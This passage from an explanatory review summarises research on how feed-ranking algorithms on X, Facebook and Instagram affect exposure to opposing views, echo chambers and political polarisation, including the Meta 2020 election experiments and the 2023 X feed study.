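X has changed its ranking since the data were collected. In August 2026, its former head of product, Nikita Bier, said that angry replies had been the largest reason people saw "ragebait", according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He said the company had since given predicted replies 15 times more weight on posts by friends, and that this had reduced such content by an order of magnitude. His account supports the suspected cause, but he gave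 no data.

The research team has built a browser extension that re-ranks feeds by users' stated values. Epstein warns that it could produce feeds that do little more than echo personal tastes, as reported in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). Milli and colleagues met the same difficulty when they ranked tweets by what users wanted to see.

### Why the models expected the opposite

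Most of the simulated recommenders choose the people or posts closest to a user's own opinion. Their designers treat similarity as a stand-in for engagement, on the assumption that people engage with what they agree with. A commercial feed predicts engagement itself. In simplified form, it gives each post the score

score = w₁·P(like) + w₂·P(reply) + …

where P is the predicted probability of each action and w is its weight. If people like posts they agree with but reply to posts they object to, the weights determine which kind of post wins. The table uses invented probabilities for three posts. The scores are in percentage points, with a weight of 1 on likes.

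| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score, reply weight 1 | Score, reply weight 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an ally | 6% | 0.1% | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| From a moderate | 3% | 0.05% | 3.05 | 4.35 |
| From a hostile opponent | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9 | 11.3 |

When likes and replies have equal weight, the feed behaves like the similarity-seeking recommenders in the models. The heavier weight on replies puts the opponent's post first, although the user is about seven times as likely to like or reply to the ally's post. The moderate's post comes last because the user is not especially likely to like it or reply to it, so a feed ranked this way shows posts from allies and opponents and leaves out moderates' posts.

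The accounts a user chooses to follow still limit how much such a feed can change what they see. If 80% of the posts available from followed accounts come from allies, and the ranking makes opponents' posts 30% more likely to appear, allies still supply about 75% of the feed. A network can therefore be strongly sorted by opinion even if its feed ranking slightly increases exposure to opponents.

An engagement-ranked feed can pull opposing camps together or drive them apart, depending on how people respond to opponents. The posts it favours are also more hostile than average. Most models leave out this hostility because they represent a post only by its position on the opinion scale.

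### Why studies disagree about echo chambers

*A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* examined 129 studies published up to the end of 2023 and found that their conclusions varied with their methods. Studies of homophily and computational studies often supported the existence of echo chambers, while studies of the content people see and surveys of their wider media use tended to challenge it. Terren and Borge's earlier review of 55 studies similarly found clear evidence of echo chambers in studies of recorded online behaviour, but not in those based on people's own reports.

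In the 2015 Facebook data, liberals' friends shared about half as much cross-cutting news as random users would have, which indicates a sorted network. Yet 24% of the news those friends shared was cross-cutting, so few liberals were cut off from the other side. People may also encounter views missing from their feeds through television, newspapers and conversations. Surveys cover these sources, but depend on people remembering accurately what they saw.

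Much of the evidence comes from the United States, where two parties make it easy to place people on a single scale. The review calls for more work in multi-party systems and outside the Global North, and on messaging and short-video platforms. It also notes that studies that find no echo chambers may be harder to publish.

### Causes that a snapshot cannot separate

Cinelli and colleagues measured the leanings of users and their neighbours over the same period, so their plots cannot show whether users chose similar neighbours or became more like them. Repeated measurements would show which came first, but a third factor, such as a news event that affects a whole community, could still change opinions and links at the same time.

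Comparing a feed with the posts available to it measures the effect of one ranking step at one moment, but doesn't show which posts would have been available without the algorithm. Milli and colleagues point out that users tend to follow accounts that appear in their feeds, so past rankings helped determine whom they follow now. Writers may also have learned to produce posts that the algorithm ranks highly. In that case, the chronological feed already reflects some of the algorithm's influence, and the comparison understates it.

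The user with 80% allies in the network and 84% in the feed might have found every ally without help, in which case algorithms added only the four-point difference between network and feed. Or the user might have started with equal numbers of allies and opponents and accepted suggestions until 80% were allies, in which case algorithms may have contributed as much as 34 points. Records of the user's current links and feed would be the same in both cases.

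## Experiments that change what real users see

Platform records cannot show how many of a user's like-minded contacts an algorithm introduced, but experiments that give randomly chosen users a different feed can help separate the causes of opinion clustering. Bail and colleagues ran one such experiment, using a bot to add opposing posts to people's Twitter feeds. Other experiments have changed how a platform selects and orders posts.

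### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on several experiments around the November 2020 US presidential election. Participants let the researchers alter their feeds for three months and answered surveys about politics before and after the election. They were not typical users. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that only 1.3% of the Facebook users who saw an invitation agreed to take part. Participants whose feeds stayed the same spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user.

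Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. Some got a feed that showed the newest posts first instead of the ranked one. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, their exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds.

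In a second experiment, reported in *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), the same team removed all reshared posts from the feeds of some of the roughly 23,000 Facebook users taking part. Those users saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on less partisan news.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the echo chamber more directly, with 23,377 users. A Facebook program estimated each user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and scored pages and groups by their audiences. In the treatment group's feeds, Facebook then ranked posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower, whatever the posts were about. The table shows how all three changes affected exposure on Facebook.

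| Feed | From like-minded sources | From opposing sources | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% | 2.6 |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | 2.6 |
| Without reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% | 2.6 |
| Like-minded sources moved down | 36.2% | below 29.5% | above 1.2 |

Like-minded sources lost 17.5 percentage points. Nyhan and colleagues found that politically mixed or moderate sources gained more than opposing ones, so opposing sources gained less than half of that amount. The limits in the last row follow from this.

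Chronological ordering and the removal of reshares left the ratio of allies to opponents unchanged, because both lost share to sources in the middle. These two experiments provide little evidence about what would happen if a platform made an echo chamber less one-sided. Only Nyhan and colleagues changed the ratio substantially.

None of the three experiments had a detectable effect on polarisation. People with chronological feeds disliked the other party as much as before, disagreed as much on issues, and were no more or less likely to vote. People without reshares knew less about the news, but their political opinions did not measurably change. Nyhan and colleagues found no effect on any of the eight measures they had chosen in advance, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. The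 result did not vary with participants' ideology or with how much like-minded content they had seen before.

One reason may be that politics takes up little of a Facebook feed, making up 6.9% of the content for the median US user. If that was also true of the participants, and like-minded sources supplied the same share of political posts as of other posts, the treatment reduced like-minded political posts from about 3.7% of the feed to 2.5%. Nyhan and colleagues also demoted non-political posts because these can signal which side a person is on, but such signals may have little influence on opinions.

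Participants also partly offset the change by engaging with a larger share of the like-minded posts they saw, though they engaged with fewer in total. In Rossi and colleagues' model, such engagement would lead the recommender to show more like-minded posts. The experiment prevented this by continuing to demote like-minded sources.

Extreme echo chambers were uncommon to begin with. Among all active adult users in the United States, about one in five got more than 75% of their content from like-minded sources, and the median user got only 14.7% from opposing sources.

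### Meta's emergency changes

While the experiments were running, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's algorithm to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the study of chronological feeds did not report these changes, although they altered the ranked feed it used for comparison. Readers could conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation, even though the study partly measured the algorithm with these temporary changes in place.

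Guess and colleagues found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. In a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. They conclude that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of the difference.

A rough estimate of how much assumes that the changes caused the entire 24% fall, affected only ranked feeds and lasted from election day on 3 November until the experiment ended on 23 December, which was 51 of its 91 days. Without them, the untrustworthy share of the ranked feed would have been about 32% smaller than that of the chronological feed, instead of 41%. If the changes had affected the whole experiment, the figure would be 22%. On either assumption, the ordinary algorithm still showed less untrustworthy content than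 a chronological feed, though by a smaller margin. The estimate is only a guide, because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently.

The original paper had warned that its results might have been different with another ranking system as the comparison. Bagchi and colleagues consider this warning insufficient because the system changed during the study. The editors of *Science*, which had published the paper, responded in 2024 with an editorial that gave the warning more prominence, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

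The dispute leaves a gap in the evidence on polarisation. If the emergency changes made the ranked feed calmer, it may have affected attitudes less than usual, and the comparison could have missed an effect of the ordinary algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues had no data on attitudes, so they could not test whether this happened. The problem is probably smaller for Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, because both groups had ranked feeds and the emergency changes would have affected both.

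### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments took a feature away from people who had used ranked feeds for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested the opposite change. In 2023, X let users choose between "For you", an algorithmic feed that adds posts from strangers, and "Following", a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow, so the researchers could run the experiment without the company's help.

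The researchers recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov. At the start, 76% used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, with equal odds, and paid them a small amount to stay on it for an average of seven weeks between July and September. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 also completed the second. About 85% said they had used the assigned feed always or most of the time.

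The design contains two experiments, one measuring the effect of turning the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who started with a chronological feed, and the other measuring the effect of turning it off among the 3,759 who started with the algorithm. The table gives the differences from people who kept their original feed, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
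|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |

All the effects in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column are. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events, turning the algorithm on moved attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Turning it off moved them 0.02 standard deviations in the same direction, which is indistinguishable from zero.

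The two effects probably differ. If the algorithm's effect were fully reversible, turning it off should have moved attitudes by −0.12. The observed change differs from that by 0.14, or nearly three standard errors.

Neither change had a detectable effect on which party people supported or on affective polarisation (dislike of the other side), although the experiment did find a shift in opinions on current issues. The combined estimate for party support and affective polarisation was −0.004 standard deviations for turning the algorithm on.

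It is less clear whether opinion polarisation increased. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. If so, the gap between the parties on these issues widened. But the sample was too small to test this difference reliably, and a shift in the average does not show how the spread of opinions changed.

The effect on exposure was also more complicated than a move into an echo chamber, because the algorithmic feed had a larger share of both conservative and liberal posts than the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to collect the first hundred posts in each participant's two feeds. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% of the chronological feed to 17.1% of the algorithmic one, and liberal posts from 32% to 33%. Posts from political activists also rose, from 22% to 27%, while those from news organisations fell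 from 27% to 11%.

The conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, whose feeds became slightly more mixed, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. For posts by activists, however, the algorithm favoured each group's own side. Milli and colleagues, who studied the same platform earlier in 2023, had also found more posts from opponents in the algorithmic feed.

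The political direction of the effect may depend on the time and place. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promotes whatever attracts engagement. That was conservative content in this setting but could be different elsewhere.

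### From the feed to the accounts people follow

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm's effect lasted because it changed whom people followed. Among participants who started with a chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who kept the chronological one. Those who switched were more likely to follow conservative activists in particular. Turning the algorithm on had no significant effect on following liberal accounts or news outlets, and turning it off had no significant effect on following any type of account.

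Chronological feeds contain only posts from followed accounts, so the algorithm can affect them only by changing whom people follow. After the experiment, people who had switched to the algorithmic feed had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not switched. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed before the experiment.

This is direct evidence that a feed can change neighbour selection. Random assignment rules out the explanation that people who already wanted to follow conservative activists had chosen the algorithmic feed. A comparison like Bakshy and colleagues' would count the newly followed accounts as the user's own choice, although many users would not have followed them without the algorithm.

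The Friedkin-Johnsen rule shows how following new accounts could make an algorithm's effect on a user's opinion last. Suppose the opinion settles halfway between a fixed inner opinion of 0 and the average position of the posts in the feed. The accounts the user follows also average 0. An algorithm adds conservative posts that raise the feed's average to 0.2, so the user's opinion rises to 0.1. If the user still follows the same accounts when the algorithm is turned off, the opinion returns to 0. But if the user has followed enough new accounts to raise the average of all followed accounts to 0.15, the opinion falls only to 0.075.

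The experiment did not turn the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. The evidence that its effects last comes from people who had used it before the study, and they might differ from those who preferred a chronological feed. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they acknowledge that unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control, could still contribute to it.

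Opinions could also persist without any new neighbours. Someone who has become convinced that an investigation is unfair may have no reason to change their mind when the feed changes. A further experiment could separate these explanations by turning the algorithm on for some users, turning it off again, and then, for half of them, removing from the feed the accounts they had followed while it was on.

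Gauthier and colleagues also use their explanation to interpret experiments in which people left a platform. In 2018, deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. In the 2020 Meta project, deactivation for six weeks reduced reported support for Trump, although the effect missed the threshold set in advance. Deactivation removes posts from followed accounts as well as the algorithm, so it could have effects that a chronological feed does not. But it also removes everything else on the platform, and people spend the time elsewhere.

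### News outlets, hostile posts and videos

Platforms can also change neighbour selection openly, by suggesting sources with opposing views. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), the economist Ro'ee Levy tested this with 37,494 US Facebook users recruited in early 2018. He offered randomly chosen participants subscriptions to up to four liberal or four conservative news outlets, and surveyed them again about two months later.

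In Levy's experiment, people who subscribed to the outlets they were offered saw more posts from those outlets in their feeds, and the news sites they visited shifted in the same political direction. But Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show them posts from an outlet they had subscribed to if the outlet opposed their views. This weakened the effect of links that users had already made, whereas X's algorithm helped to create new ones.

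Levy found that news from the other side slightly reduced dislike of the opposing party, by about 0.03 standard deviations compared with like-minded news, but found no evidence that it changed political opinions. In Bail and colleagues' experiment, Republicans moved away from the opposing views. The type of content may explain some of the difference, because Levy's participants received professional news from outlets they chose to accept, while the bot in Bail and colleagues' experiment reposted prominent partisans.

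In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues had 1,256 X users run a browser extension for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. The extension used a language model to identify posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility between parties, then moved these posts down the feed for some participants and up for others.

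People felt warmer towards the other party when they saw fewer such posts and colder when they saw more, by slightly more than 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100 in each case. The effects did not detectably differ between Democrats and Republicans. Experiments on platform features usually require the platform's cooperation, as Tucker and Allen note in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*. The browser extension made that cooperation unnecessary, but it could only reorder posts that X had already selected.

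Nyhan and colleagues' treatment also reduced uncivil language but did not change affective polarisation. This may be because it targeted hostility less precisely than the experiment on X did. A rude post about football counts as uncivil but gives no reason to dislike the other party. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the effect on X was stronger because the extension acted on the content itself instead of on its source or the whole algorithm.

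Liu and colleagues built a site that resembled YouTube and contained real YouTube videos. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they altered YouTube's recommendations to be either balanced or slanted towards one side. Some versions imitated a filter bubble, and others a "rabbit hole" of increasingly one-sided videos. Even strong changes to the recommendations had little effect on policy attitudes. Short sessions on an unfamiliar site cannot show what happens when people watch such videos for years, but the results indicate that a single session of slanted recommendations is unlikely to change many people's minds.

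### Weeks and years

Most of these experiments lasted between ten days and three months, but ranked feeds have been in use for more than a decade. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that removing a cause for a few weeks does not reveal its accumulated effect. In their analogy, most long-time users of a language app would remain fluent after a week without it, but that would not show that the app had taught them nothing.

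Multiplying a short-term effect by the number of weeks would also be misleading. If the shift of 0.12 standard deviations on X recurred every seven weeks, users would move by almost 0.9 standard deviations a year and soon reach an extreme.

The shift that Gauthier and colleagues measured seems to level off. After seven weeks, 25.2% of the people who had moved from a chronological feed to the algorithm considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who kept a chronological feed and 23.4% of long-time users of the algorithm who kept it. For negative views of Zelensky, the figures were 40.9%, 33.4% and 41.0%, in the same order. On both questions, new users of the algorithm had come to resemble long-time users. The groups differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the effect stops growing.

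The questions were about current events, and opinions on these may change faster than party loyalty. Affective polarisation could take more than seven weeks to respond, and a seven-week experiment cannot distinguish a slow effect from no effect.

Longer experiments are difficult because platforms keep changing. Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that the study of chronological feeds took place before Instagram moved heavily towards algorithmic recommendations in 2021, so nobody can repeat it under the same conditions. The results from X likewise come from the algorithm it used in the summer of 2023. To measure the effect of a current feed, researchers need to repeat their experiments regularly and record changes to the algorithm.

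### One user at a time

In all of these studies, researchers changed the feeds of scattered individuals while nearly everyone those people knew kept the old feed, so the old algorithm still partly shaped what participants saw. A user with a chronological feed, for example, still saw posts that friends had found through the algorithm and passed on. Nyhan and colleagues could only select from posts that participants' friends, groups and pages had shared, and most of the people sharing them still had the ordinary ranking.

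An experiment on individuals also leaves out the effect of friends on each other. Suppose a new feed moves a user's opinion by 0.1 directly, and the user then moves by half of the average shift among their friends. If only this user gets the new feed, their friends don't move and the total shift is 0.1. If everybody gets it, each person moves by 0.2, because 0.1 plus half of 0.2 is 0.2. The experiment would then find only half of the effect of giving everybody the new feed.

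Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount an experiment in which Facebook let some US users tell their friends that they had voted and see how many others had done so. The messages led directly to about 60,000 additional votes, and their influence on friends led to another 280,000.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect experiments on individuals to generally underestimate effects, and argue that this may partly explain the small or absent effects in the Meta studies. But if people in the example moved away from their friends by half of the friends' shift, giving everyone the feed would move each person by only 0.067, and the experiment on individuals would overstate the effect. Voting also differs from opinion polarisation because friends who encourage each other to vote all push in the same direction. In a divided network, friends' influence may reinforce a shift within one camp and counteract it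 in another.

Changing one feed at a time also cannot show whether a network segregates. When a user follows a new account, that user's neighbours change, but the neighbours keep their own opinions and links. Many of the simulations described earlier depend on changed opinions leading other people to follow or unfollow accounts, and on the recommender learning from those choices. The results from X confirm that the feed can change which accounts a user follows, but they do not measure the rest of this process.

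An alternative is to assign whole communities to different feeds, so that most of a participant's friends get the same treatment. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that platforms have long used such designs to test their own products, and that researchers have run one on Reddit, where forums provide ready-made groups. The disadvantage is a loss of precision, because members of a community tend to be alike. For communities of m people whose attitudes have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

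effective sample = total sample/[1 + (m − 1)·ρ]

If an experiment randomises 50 communities of 100 users each, and outcomes within a community have a correlation of 0.05, its 5,000 users give about as much precision as 840 unconnected individuals. The smallest effect it could detect would be about 2.4 times as large as with 5,000 unconnected individuals, for example about 0.29 standard deviations instead of 0.12. Detecting the smaller shift would take many more communities. Links between communities would still carry some of the effect to the comparison group.

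### What people learn to post

Feeds can affect readers by changing what other people post. In the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that ranking rewards some messages, so people who post learn what will spread, and over time this changes the supply of posts available to everyone. Clementson therefore considers the mixed results on short-term persuasion compatible with serious risks from ranking.

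Experiments that change only what people read miss ranking's effect on what people write, because both groups' feeds draw on the same posts. Suppose 20% of political posts were hostile before a platform introduced ranking, and writers seeking attention have since raised this to 30%. If the ranked feed shows 35% and a chronological feed shows 30%, an experiment comparing them would find a difference of 5 percentage points, although ranking has added 15 in total.

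Munger similarly suggests that social media's largest effect by far is the influence of audience feedback on the people who produce content. If he is right, experiments on readers mostly measure a secondary effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that platforms could change what people see by changing what they reward creators for producing.

Experimental evidence indicates that the posts people see affect what they write. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*, Stalinski and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from randomly chosen users for six weeks. These users spent less time on the three platforms and more on others, and their own posts became less toxic. If a platform hid toxic posts from everyone, toxicity could fall further as users saw each other's milder posts.

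Clementson's argument concerns the attention that people's own posts receive. The result does not test this directly, because people may write more politely by imitating what they read. A platform could test it by reducing the reach of hostile posts written by a random selection of users, leaving those users' own feeds unchanged, and recording what they write over the following months.
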